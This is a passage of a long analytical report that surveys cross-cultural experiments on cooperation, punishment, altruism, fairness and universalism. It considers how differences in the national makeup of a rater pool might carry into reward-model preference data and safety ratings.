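| Istanbul, both games in sequence (Herrmann and colleagues) | 5.4 | 7.1 | No (p = 0.33) |
| Istanbul, one game each (Gürdal and colleagues) | 6.1 | 10.9 | Yes (p = 0.02) |

In the original experiment, punishment seemed not to work in Istanbul. In the new experiment, which left out the discouraging first game, it worked fairly well, although students still earned less than they did without punishment because punishing used up so many tokens. First-round contributions in the punishment game were also higher, averaging 9.1 tokens in the new experiment compared with 6.5 in the original.

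The order of play explains at most part of the difference between cities. Istanbul's contributions of 10.9 tokens are still far below Boston's 18.0, and the Boston students had also played the game without punishment first. But the gap shrinks by about a third, from 10.9 tokens to 7.1. Gürdal and colleagues think the same would happen in six other cities, including Athens, Samara and Riyadh, where groups also varied widely in their first contributions and tended to stay near that level, but nobody has yet run the separate games there. The two Istanbul experiments were also years apart, and the second had smaller sessions, so the order of play may not be the only thing that changed.

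### How much of the variation is cultural

Even in cities with high average contributions, some students gave nothing. Gächter and colleagues used the data from the 16 cities to work out how much of the variation in contributions came from culture. They grouped the cities into six cultural zones, taking four from a map based on the World Values Survey. For the other two, they paired Greece with Turkey because they score similarly on another set of cultural measures, and put the two Arabic-speaking cities together.

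In the game without punishment, students' cultural zone accounted for 3.9% of the variation in contributions. The group of four they played in accounted for 29.3%, stable differences between individuals for 16.0%, and the round for 7.4%. The remaining 43.4% was unexplained. When players could punish, the share due to culture rose more than fivefold, to about a fifth, while individual differences accounted for less.

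The 3.9% is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between zones were also highly significant in a separate test that counted each group as a single observation. Contributions within a zone were mostly similar.

A share of 3.9% means that a zone's average typically differs from the overall average by about a fifth as much as a single contribution does (the square root of 0.039 is about 0.2). Knowing that a student is from Seoul would therefore barely help to predict what that student will do. The difference between zones could matter more for a reward model, because averaging over many raters removes personal quirks but keeps any tendency the raters share.

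The condition without punishment is closer to rating, because raters normally work alone, don't see one another's choices and can't fine a colleague for choosing the wrong response. Cultures differ most in the condition with punishment, where players also react most to one another, and raters react to one another very little.

### Beliefs or preferences

People with the same regard for others will contribute different amounts if they expect different things of their group, as Ana and Ben did in the previous section. In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used an experiment to measure expectations and preferences separately among students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. They chose Morocco and Turkey because surveys place them culturally far from the United States and Britain.

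The game had the same payoffs as in the 16 cities but lasted one round, so nobody could build a reputation or settle a score. Each student made three decisions:

1. They chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do.
2. They filled in a table stating what they would contribute if the other three gave 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20. For one random member of each group, the table determined the real contribution, which gave everyone a reason to fill it in honestly.
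3. They guessed what the other three had contributed on average and earned money for a good guess.

A student's first decision can be predicted from their table, which measures their attitude to cooperation, and their guess, which measures how much they expect others to contribute. If the table lists a contribution of 4 tokens when others average 8, and the student expects an average of 8, the predicted contribution is 4.

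| | US | UK | Morocco | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 106 | 88 | 80 | 86 |
| Expected contribution of others | 8.9 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Own contribution | 7.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, were the most common type in all four countries and made up a similar proportion of people in each. But for each extra token from the others, American and British students added 0.44 tokens, while Moroccan and Turkish students added about 0.29. At an expected average of 8 tokens, the estimated difference between the two pairs of countries was roughly half a token.

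In a simulation, Weber and colleagues attributed 37% of the gap in contributions to beliefs and 14% to attitudes. They conclude that societies differ in cooperation mainly because people expect different things of each other. Earlier experiments using the same kind of table also found similar shares of conditional cooperators in Western and other samples (59% and 51%, not a significant difference). Free riders were more common in the Western samples, at 21% against 12%.

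The conclusion is reasonable for the four countries together but fits Turkey badly. Turkish students expected almost as much of others as American and British students did, but contributed 1.4 to 2.2 tokens less. The difference in beliefs comes mostly from Morocco. Beliefs and attitudes together also leave about half of the overall gap unexplained, and some of that could be a difference in preferences that the table did not capture.

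The students also played one round with punishment. Students in Morocco and Turkey punished free riders about as much as those in the United States and Britain did. Antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey and slightly higher in the United States and Britain, the opposite of what the 16-city experiment would suggest. Players can't take revenge in a single round, so this result supports the view that much of the antisocial punishment in the longer game was retaliation. But earlier one-round experiments in Russia did find antisocial punishment, so revenge can't explain all of it.

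### What a rater would carry into a judgement

If societies differ mostly in what people expect of others, most of the difference seen in the game should disappear in the rating task, where people rarely have to predict what strangers will do.

In the four-country data, the American and British students contributed about 2.3 tokens more than the Moroccan and Turkish students. If attitudes explain 14% of that gap, they account for roughly a third of a token out of 20. If preferences also accounted for the entire unexplained half, the total would be about 1.4 tokens. Both figures are much smaller than the 12-token range between cities that people tend to remember from the punishment experiment.

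Antisocial punishment probably transfers even less, because raters haven't been fined and so have nobody to get back at. Any effect would most likely appear in prompts about retaliation, such as a user asking for help humiliating a colleague who reported them. Raters who consider revenge normal might prefer a response that helps, but none of these experiments measured that attitude directly.

Raters' beliefs about other people could still influence their ratings in another way. Suppose a user asks whether to pay their share of a communal roof repair before the neighbours have paid theirs. One response advises paying now, and the other advises waiting for the rest to pay. A rater who lives where neighbours usually pay may prefer the first response, and one who lives where they often don't may prefer the second, though both may care equally about the neighbours. Preference data would contain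 only their choices, so a reward model trained on the second rater's judgements would score cautious advice more highly and could appear to have less regard for others.

Differences in trust should affect only raters' judgments on questions whose best answer depends on what other people will do, such as advice about taxes, shared costs, lending or trusting strangers. They should not affect how raters judge responses to a request to write something cruel about a classmate. So if raters from two countries disagree about shared costs but agree about the classmate, they probably differ in trust more than in regard for others.

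### Differences within countries

Bigoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Italy, where people in the north cooperate more than people in the south. Their 2019 study, *At the root of the north-south cooperation gap in Italy*, found similar conditional cooperation in both regions, but people in the north expected others to cooperate more, according to a summary by Weber and colleagues. The result suggests that regions with the same language and national government can differ fairly widely in cooperation without differing much in preferences.

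In *Rice Farming and the Origins of Cooperative Behavior*, Zhou, Alysandratos and Naef examined whether farming in China could explain such gaps. Growing rice in flooded fields requires villages to build and maintain irrigation together, and neighbours can easily see who isn't doing their share. The researchers hypothesized that this produced norms of cooperating and punishing shirkers that people still hold after their families have stopped farming.

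The participants were 524 students, nearly all in their first year and Han Chinese, at one university in each of four provinces. Paddy fields cover 78% of the cultivated land in Zhejiang and 84% in Hunan, but about 2% in Hebei and Shandong. The students played eight rounds without punishment and then eight with it.

Without punishment, groups from rice areas contributed 11% more than other groups, or about 1.0 token out of 20, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.07). With punishment, they contributed 15% more, or about 1.4 tokens (p = 0.01). Students from rice areas also assigned 50% more punishment points to free riders. In a direct comparison, they punished cooperators no more than other students did, although a regression found a very small difference.

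Zhou and colleagues' results held when they controlled for local income and the students' thinking styles, and when they used the land's suitability for rice instead of the area planted. When they controlled for slope, soil and land cover, however, the difference without punishment was no longer significant, while the difference with punishment remained. The study also covered only four universities, which is a small sample for a claim about regions. Both rice provinces are in the south and the other two are in the north, so any other difference between northern and southern China could be contributing.

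The figures from China suggest that a country is a rather coarse unit for describing a rater pool. A developer who hires 50 people in Hangzhou may get a different pool from one who hires 50 in Shijiazhuang. But not every division within a country matters. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports an experiment in Spain that found no significant difference in contributions between gitanos (Spanish Roma) and other participants.

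### A sample of 125 countries

The experiments discussed so far each compare a small number of places. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) have by far the widest coverage. For *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, they added a cooperation experiment to the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll and collected decisions from 50,339 people in 125 countries, with a median of 420 people per country. The samples represent each country's population aged 15 and over.

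The researchers kept the game simple because, in trials, people in some countries didn't understand a version with a sliding scale of contributions. Interviewers told each person that they might be matched with a stranger from their own country. In the American version, each person could take either $100 or $70. If both people took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. In other countries, they converted the amounts according to local prices.

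Worldwide, 69% of people chose the cooperative option. A majority did so in 121 of the 125 countries, but the share ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in the highest countries, including Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. By region, it was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa (56%) and highest in Australia and New Zealand (86%). The spread between countries was four times what chance alone would produce.

Andre and colleagues found that cooperation rates differed more between countries that were further apart culturally. They measured cultural distance by how differently people in two countries answer the World Values Survey, and an increase of one standard deviation went with a cooperation gap 4.2 percentage points wider. Cooperation was also higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between the cooperation rate and the logarithm of GDP per person.

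These are the strongest data for the claim that populations differ, but the game measures several things at once. The $30 sacrifice is certain, whereas the donation depends on the stranger. Suppose a person values each dollar donated at v dollars in their own pocket and thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability p. They should cooperate if

400 × p × v > 30

Someone who expects 90% of others to cooperate should cooperate if v is above about 0.08, while someone who expects 30% to cooperate needs a v of at least 0.25, three times as much concern for the same cause. Beliefs can therefore produce differences in cooperation here, as they can in the public goods game. The researchers found that people in countries with higher cooperation also expected more of it.

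The value v also depends on how much a person worries about the climate and whether they trust a foreign charity. After adjusting for prices, $30 buys about the same everywhere, but it is a larger share of a poor person's income, which may explain some of the correlation with GDP. A low rate in Egypt could reflect any of these factors or less concern for strangers.

In one respect, this game is closer to rating than the laboratory games are. The researchers planned to pay only one in ten participants, in only one of the 114 countries where payment was possible. Any given decision had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, so the expected cost of cooperating was less than three cents. People were therefore largely stating what they thought they would or should do, which is roughly what a rater does.

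Romano and colleagues had about 18,000 people in 42 countries play a two-person cooperation game online (*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 2021). They report that people everywhere cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, and that the gap was similar across countries. Countries differed in how readily people cooperated with strangers in general. If ratings follow the same pattern, changing the mix of countries in the rater pool would change which nations raters favour but have little effect on how strongly they favour their own.

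### The meta-analysis that found almost no difference

The largest review of the literature, however, found very little variation between societies after adjusting for ten characteristics of the studies. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies in which people made costly decisions to cooperate with strangers. Cultural groupings explained none of the variation, nor did any other factor tested, including the rule of law, trust and religion. The researchers had registered their 17 hypotheses in advance, which makes it hard to argue that they went looking for a null result. Repeating the analysis with 514 studies from 41 American states gave the same result.

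Andre and colleagues object that the studies in the meta-analysis differ too much to be comparable. Some allowed punishment or communication and others didn't, and group sizes and payments varied. About 80% of the samples were Western. For countries with few studies, the estimate may depend heavily on how well the statistical adjustment works. The resulting country scores do not correlate with those from the 125-country experiment or from Romano and colleagues, as one would expect if the meta-analysis scores were mostly noise.

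Even the experiments that each used one method in every location don't agree very well with each other. The 125-country scores correlate at only about 0.3 with the scores from Romano and colleagues, and at about 0.4 with those from the 16 cities. A country that looks cooperative in one game may look average in another. It therefore seems unwise for developers to treat cooperativeness as a fixed national trait when choosing raters.

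The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. "Very little" variation is close to the 3.9% that culture explained in the 16 cities when players couldn't punish each other. The large differences come from games with punishment and from the climate game, where attitudes to global warming may widen them. Most of the evidence is compatible with small average differences between societies in plain cooperation with strangers.

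### Students and small pools

Most of these experiments used students. Herrmann and colleagues chose them because undergraduates in different countries are similar in age and education, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the society they live in. But students may not resemble the rest of their society, and they may be a more privileged group in some countries than in others.

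Student samples may be less of a problem than usual for predicting how raters behave, because the labellers in OpenAI's survey were mostly young graduates who resembled these students more than a cross-section of their countries. The 125-country experiment also suggests that the choice of sample matters somewhat. Its results matched the 16-city results more closely, and with stronger statistical evidence, when Andre and colleagues included only people aged 35 or below who had finished secondary school.

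The small size of the pools is a more serious weakness. Melbourne's average comes from 40 students in ten groups, and members of a group influence each other. Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, analysed ten datasets and found that differences between groups typically account for 20% to 50% of the variation in contributions after the first few rounds. With groups of four, this makes Melbourne's 40 students equivalent to 16 to 25 independent people. Averages from pools of this size can easily differ by a token or two without any cultural difference. Without punishment, Zurich and St. Gallen were 0.8 tokens apart, although both are in German-speaking Switzerland. Boston and Nottingham were 2.4 apart, slightly more than the gap between the two pairs of countries in the four-country experiment.

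National groups within a rater pool can be even smaller, like the four or so Filipino labellers in OpenAI's survey. Suppose raters' judgements varied as contributions did in the game without punishment, where a zone's typical deviation from the overall average was about a fifth of an individual's. The average of four raters would then typically differ from their country's true average by about half of an individual's typical deviation, more than twice the cultural difference. A developer would need about 25 raters from each country to reduce this error to the size of the cultural difference.

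## How giving and views of fairness differ between societies

Researchers have compared societies using dictator games, spectator experiments, and ultimatum bargaining. Dictators and spectators don't have to guess what other people will do, so their choices avoid the main ambiguity of cooperation games.

### Bargaining in cities and villages

In 1991 Roth and three co-authors published an ultimatum game experiment with students in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Proposers in Jerusalem and Tokyo offered less than proposers in the other two cities. If responders everywhere had wanted the same share, these lower offers should have been rejected more often, but they weren't. Roth and his co-authors concluded that the cities differed in what people considered a reasonable offer, not in how hard they bargained. Such differences could plausibly carry over to rating, since people can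 apply their idea of a reasonable division to a text as easily as to their own money.

Henrich and his co-authors then ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In their 2001 results, average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every low offer, while some responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. According to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), people in all 15 societies departed substantially from pure selfishness. A society's involvement in markets and the payoff to cooperation in its economy predicted how its members played, but their individual characteristics did not.

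In 2006 the same research group reported a version of the dictator game in which a third person could pay to fine a dictator who had shared too little. People in every population punished more as divisions became more unequal, but how much they would pay varied widely. Populations that punished more also tended to give more as dictators. In 2010 the group reported that offers were higher in communities that bought more of their food, and among people who belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam).

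The link with markets is hard to interpret because villages that start trading often get schools, roads and missionaries at about the same time, and 15 societies are too few to separate these influences with much confidence. Lamba and Mace found in 2011 that villages of a single Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, differed about as much in a public goods game as whole societies had in earlier studies, which suggests that some of the apparent differences between cultures are differences between villages. The broader idea that rich market societies treat strangers more impartially has also found little support in later and much larger surveys.

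The range from 26% to 58% shows how far human societies can differ, but few raters are foragers, and the range probably overstates the differences between educated people in Manila, Nairobi and Denver.

### Altruism and reciprocity in 76 countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured altruism using the Global Preferences Survey, which was part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll. The survey covered 80,000 people in representative samples, typically of about 1,000 per country.

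The researchers could not afford to run paid experiments everywhere, so they first ran them in Germany alongside a long list of survey questions and kept the questions that best predicted what people did with real money. For altruism, they kept one question about how much people would donate if they unexpectedly received €1,000 (converted according to local incomes) and another about how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The donation question makes up 63.5% of the altruism score.

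For positive reciprocity, people imagined that a stranger had taken them to their destination when they were lost, and chose a thank-you present worth between €5 and €30. They also rated their own willingness to return a favour. The measure of negative reciprocity uses only people's ratings of their own willingness to take revenge and to punish unfair treatment of themselves or someone else.

| | Share of variation that lies between countries |
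|---|---|
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% |

The remaining variation, roughly nine-tenths, is between people in the same country. Some of it is noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. This noise makes the share of variation between countries look smaller than it is. Falk and colleagues put the usual correlation between repeated answers at 0.5 to 0.6. Dividing altruism's 12.3% between-country share by those figures raises it to 20% to 25%, so most of the variation is still within countries.

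Altruism was highest on average in the United States, Canada and Australia as a group, at 0.26 standard deviations above the world average, and lowest in Eastern Europe, at 0.22 below. South and East Asia were above average and Western Europe slightly below, so there is no simple divide between the West and everywhere else. In the survey's country data, the United States and the Philippines have the same average for altruism, 0.38. By this measure, replacing American raters with Filipino ones would make no difference if both groups were typical of their countries.

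Countries with more altruism also had more positive reciprocity (a correlation of 0.71), but neither trait was correlated with negative reciprocity. A country's people may therefore be both generous and vengeful, and raters chosen for generosity wouldn't necessarily favor restraint when a user wants to get even with someone.

Self-ratings may be a weak basis for comparing countries. People who call themselves very willing to give may be comparing themselves with their neighbours, who differ between countries. Country averages on a World Values Survey question about doing something for the good of society had a correlation of only 0.20 with the new altruism scores, which was not statistically significant. Falk and colleagues suggest that the older question captures a particular, societal kind of altruism. If two reasonable questions about altruism produce such different country rankings, neither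 ranking is a safe guide to hiring raters.

### Luck and merit

In the donation question, people imagine giving up something of their own. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, instead asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to act as spectators, who give up nothing themselves. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

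The team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and matched them in pairs. One worker in each pair had earned $6 and the other nothing. Each spectator then made one real decision about one pair, with amounts adjusted for local prices. Gallup's interviewers assigned spectators at random to one of three conditions:

- **Luck:** a lottery had decided who got the $6. The spectator could leave the money as it was, change the division to $4.50 and $1.50, or split it equally.
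- **Merit:** the more productive worker had earned the $6. The options were the same.
- **Efficiency:** a lottery had decided, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost. An equal split left each worker with $2.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues measured inequality as the gap between the two workers' final payments divided by the total. This measure is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. In a 2020 draft of *Fairness Across the World*, they reported that spectators accepted 0.26 more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck. Making redistribution costly raised accepted inequality by only 0.05.

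Neither the Fehr–Schmidt formula nor the basic Charness–Rabin formula can explain the larger effect, because the possible payments were identical under luck and merit. Almås and colleagues therefore gave the spectator an explicit view of what is fair. If y is the amount that goes to the worker who had nothing, the spectator's satisfaction is

V = −β(y − m)² − (cy)²

Here m is the amount the spectator thinks the poorer worker should have, β is the weight on fairness, and c is the cost of moving money. When moving money is free (c = 0), the spectator chooses y = m. When c = 1, the best choice is mβ/(β + 1), so a spectator with β = 4 gives the poorer worker 80% of m.

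Differences in m correspond to three views of fairness. Egalitarians want an equal split whatever caused the inequality. Meritocrats want an equal split after a lottery but accept inequality that comes from performance. Libertarians, in the researchers' sense, accept inequality from either source. Because each spectator saw only one condition, the researchers could not tell which view a given person held, but they could estimate each view's share of a country's population. If 80% of a country's spectators accepted inequality from performance and 40% of a separate group accepted inequality from luck, the estimate would be 20% egalitarians, 40% libertarians and 40% meritocrats. This calculation assumes that hardly anyone accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from performance.

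Countries differed mainly in how much inequality due to luck spectators accepted, which was lowest in Norway and highest in China. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The share of meritocrats was higher in richer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per person was 0.62) and quite small in China and India. The cost of redistribution had little effect in almost every country, and it significantly increased the inequality spectators accepted in only about a third of them.

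The table shows where six countries rank among the 60. A rank of 1 means that spectators accepted the least inequality.

| | Inequality due to luck | Inequality due to merit |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Philippines | 23 | 4 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

The United States, the Philippines and Bangladesh were the three most common nationalities in the survey of OpenAI's labellers. Americans and Filipinos ranked close together on luck but near opposite ends on merit. The ranks somewhat exaggerate this contrast, because country averages were closer together for merit than for luck, and in most countries each average rests on only about 330 people. Still, the results suggest that if two users describe the same unequal bonus, and in one case the higher-paid colleague had done more work, American raters would be more likely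 than Filipino or Bangladeshi raters to prefer a response that defends the pay gap in that case.

Neither side of that disagreement is more caring than the other. A spectator who takes $3 from the more productive worker helps one person at the other's expense, and both the egalitarian and the meritocrat could say they were treating people fairly. A reward model trained on Bangladeshi judgements might score equal treatment more highly without giving more weight to people's welfare overall.

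Wealth does not fully explain these views either. In an earlier, similar experiment in two rich countries, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries had about the same share of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

Luck may mean different things in different places. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that people in some cultures believe nothing happens by chance. A spectator who thinks that fate or God chose the lottery winner may leave the money alone for that reason, not because they think chance is a fair way to distribute it. Tungodden also described a follow-up in which Chinese five-year-olds accepted almost as much inequality from luck as Chinese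 adults did, while Norwegian children accepted practically none. The difference evidently starts early, but this doesn't show what the children understood by luck.

Prompts also rarely specify whether someone earned their advantage. Suppose a user asks how to share a bonus between two salespeople, one of whom sold more in a richer district. A meritocratic rater will accept an unequal split if they attribute the higher sales to effort, but not if they attribute them to the district. Almås and colleagues (in the 2020 draft) found that people in richer countries were more inclined to attribute inequality to background factors, such as family opportunities, and that beliefs of this kind were uncorrelated with the choices people made as spectators. Two pools with the same mix of fairness views could therefore produce different preference data because they make different assumptions about the missing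 facts.

### Near and distant recipients

In the luck and merit experiment, both workers were strangers to the spectator. Many real requests involve a choice between someone close to the user and someone distant, as when a manager asks whether to hire a cousin over an equally qualified applicant. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) studied this kind of choice with 63,788 people in 60 countries, nearly all of them interviewed by telephone for the 2020 Gallup World Poll.

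Each person imagined having $1,000 (scaled to national income) and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the same country and the other was drawn from a list of closer people: a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion, and someone of the same ethnic background. In a third question, one recipient was a stranger from the person's own country and the other was a stranger from anywhere in the world. The researchers called the percentage given to the more distant recipient universalism, so a person who always divides equally scores 50.

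The score measures how people weigh others against one another, not how generous they are. If utility is logarithmic, as the researchers assume, someone who gives a share s to the nearer recipient weighs that person's welfare s/(1 − s) times as heavily as the stranger's. The nearer recipient's average share was about 63%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.7. In China, where strangers received about 26% on average, the corresponding weight is 2.8. In Ethiopia, where they received 46%, it is 1.2.

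Sub-Saharan Africa was below average on altruism in the Global Preferences Survey but had some of the highest universalism scores in the world. Both results can hold because a person can give away little and still divide it evenly. Universalism seems more relevant to raters than altruism, since raters give nothing away.

Country accounted for 8.4% of the variation in universalism. Participants split equally in half of all decisions and gave everything to the nearer person in 15%. They gave strangers relatively little in East and South Asia and in Eastern Europe, and relatively more in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. The Philippines ranked 11th most universalist of the 60 countries, the United States 19th and Bangladesh 43rd.

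Cappelen and colleagues also found that richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24 with the logarithm of income, p = 0.07). This conflicts with Henrich and others' view that rich Western societies are unusually impartial. It also gives little reason to extend the link between markets and offers in small-scale societies to modern countries. It doesn't directly contradict that link, because proposers in those societies were dividing their own money with one anonymous person.

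How universalist people are also depends on the kind of social distance involved. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more universalist when choosing between fellow citizens than when choosing between a fellow citizen and a foreigner, while Western Europeans were particularly universalist towards foreigners. Romano and colleagues found that favouritism towards compatriots was about equally strong everywhere, but the universalism survey suggests that it varies more when people have no money at stake. Changing the makeup of the rater pool might therefore change both how strongly a reward model favours users' compatriots and which compatriots it favours.

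Half of the respondents were asked what they thought was morally right, but this wording changed the average share for the nearer person by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant difference. Many people apparently consider it right to favour a friend. Asking raters which response is more ethical may therefore do little to reduce favouritism unless they are also told that strangers should count equally.

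In 11% of decisions, people gave less to the nearer person, and the researchers found strong signs that many of these answers were the wrong way round. For example, people who appeared to give most to strangers were less likely to report having recently helped one. The researchers reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, and nearly all of the findings were similar without this step. All the choices were hypothetical, although in earlier American tests such choices had correlated strongly with choices about real money. This is less of a drawback than usual for predicting ratings, because the people in a chatbot's answer are usually hypothetical too.

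### Online workers

These surveys all sampled the general population, but companies have often recruited raters through online labour markets. The most direct comparisons of such workers involve the United States and India, which have supplied most of Mechanical Turk's workforce.

In a 2013 study, Raihani, Mace and Lamba had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play a dictator game with $1, $5 or $10. Indian participants gave away a smaller share when the stakes were higher, and they accounted for the whole effect of stakes in the study. Ten dollars was worth considerably more in India, so these workers may have been responding to the larger sacrifice rather than showing less concern for the other player. If so, the difference should disappear when people rate texts, since they give up no money by doing so.

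Nishi, Christakis and Rand compared American and Indian workers in 2017 using a repeated public goods game in which players were connected in networks. In the first round, before anyone knew how their neighbours would behave, most Americans cooperated and most Indians didn't. In later rounds, the gap was about the same among players whose neighbours had just cooperated. When neighbours had not cooperated, a large majority of each group didn't cooperate either. Low expectations of others therefore probably don't explain the whole difference between these workers.

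Both experiments put the workers' own money at stake, so neither tests the judgements that matter most for preference data. A better test would ask working raters in several countries to make the luck and merit decisions or answer the $1,000 question. The 60-country fairness experiment used Mechanical Turk workers as recipients of the money, not as judges.

### From a country's average to one rater

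Suppose one country's average altruism is a standard deviation above the typical country's and another's is a standard deviation below, which is a large gap by the standards of the Global Preferences Survey. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the first country will be more altruistic than a person picked at random from the second about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average. For universalism the figure is about 67%.

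A country's average is therefore a poor basis for choosing individual raters, and it would be unfair to reject someone because of it. It is more useful for predicting the average of a large pool, but only if the pool resembles the country. Raters are usually younger and better educated than the general population, and they may differ from it in ways that vary by country.

Cappelen and colleagues found that people with a university degree were more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries but tended to be less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. People living in large cities showed the same pattern. If a company hires urban graduates everywhere, its American raters will probably be more universalist than the average American, and its Bangladeshi raters less universalist than the average Bangladeshi. The gap between the two groups of raters would then be wider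 than the gap between the two countries. The average Filipino is more universalist than the average American, so hiring urban graduates in both countries could shrink or reverse that gap.

These effects are small, at most a few percentage points of the money. But the differences between countries are not very large either, with a standard deviation of about five points, so selection could easily change the order of two similar countries. Developers could instead survey the raters themselves. The whole Global Preferences Survey had to fit into seven or eight minutes of interview time, so it would add little time to the screening tests that developers already give.

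## Whether raters from different cultures judge texts differently

Societies differ somewhat in how people treat strangers and in what they consider fair. A rater pool can pass these differences on to a reward model only if they also appear when people choose between two written responses, not only when spectators divide money between strangers.

Most of the direct evidence concerns a related matter, which is whether people from different countries agree about what is harmful or offensive.

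### Eight datasets of safety ratings

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for datasets that could settle whether raters from different cultures judge texts differently. They followed citations from well-known safety datasets, searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing, computer vision and fairness, and found 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets recorded both where the raters came from and demographics such as age and gender, and two of those eight contain ratings of images.

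The researchers assigned every rater to a cultural zone, preferring country of birth or longest residence to current residence because recent migrants may not yet share local values. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone, so this method would group OpenAI's Filipino labellers with Guatemalans.

To separate raters from the material they happened to see, Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models, which start from

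rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + error

They then added the rater's age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and finally cultural zone. At each step they tested whether the model's fit to the ratings improved by more than chance would explain, and measured how far the unexplained variation in raters' strictness (rater variance) fell.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Fall in rater variance from adding zone to demographics | Items only one cultural group would call unsafe |
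|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | None | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 18.5% | – |
| PRISM | Chatbot responses | about 1,300 | 1.1% | – |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) | 1 of 9 items |
| D3 | Offensiveness of comments | about 4,300 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
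| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | about 1,000 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | about 1,400 | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Adding the zone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced rater variance by an average of 4.6%. Adding the zone without demographics reduced it by an average of 5.1%, about the same as demographics alone (5.3%).

These averages depend heavily on CulturalFrames. Without it, the 4.6% drops to 2.7%. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged a different set of images, so some of its large effect may come from differences between the images rather than between the raters.

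### The estimate that 10% of items would slip through

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a culturally narrow pool of raters would judge something safe that another culture considers unsafe. They divided raters into four groups using the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

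For each item, they calculated the probability that a majority of each group would call it unsafe. They flagged the item if it was more likely than not that one group would call it unsafe and all the others would call it safe. A developer with no raters from that one group would probably treat the item as safe.

The researchers put the share of such items at roughly 10%, or 915 of the 7,967 items in the six datasets with enough ratings. This is a share of all items, although the researchers describe it in their conclusion as a share of unsafe ones. Raising the probability cutoff from 50% to 70% reduces it to about 3%.

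Some of the flagged items must be due to chance. If people everywhere were evenly split on an item and two groups of three raters judged it, the method would flag it about 22% of the time, even though culture made no difference. Most of the datasets have many more raters per item, which leaves fewer items this close to an even split. Repeating the calculation with raters shuffled between the groups would show how many flags to expect from chance alone.

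Some disagreements between raters from different cultures are easy to understand. One comment said it was time for the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. Another post praised Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival countries.

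Developers can't yet fill such gaps with simulated raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested four language models, two of them fine-tuned on the ratings, and none reliably predicted how each cultural group would judge an item. On D3, the models did not consistently beat simply labeling every item unsafe.

### Why a small share of variance can matter

A 5% fall in rater variance makes almost no difference to most items, but it can reverse the verdict on contested ones. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose that membership explains 5% of the variation in strictness. The groups' averages are then about 0.45 standard deviations apart. If a text is two standard deviations worse than what the average rater will tolerate, 99% of the stricter group and 97% of the other group will call it unsafe. If it is exactly at the average rater's limit, the figures are 59% and 41%, so the two groups reach opposite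 majority verdicts. (This ignores random error in individual ratings.)

When raters compare two responses, as they do for preference data, differences in their overall strictness cancel out. Someone who finds everything a little more harmful than a colleague does will usually still pick the same response. Culture affects comparisons only if it changes how raters weigh one consideration against another, such as a third party's feelings against the user's wishes.

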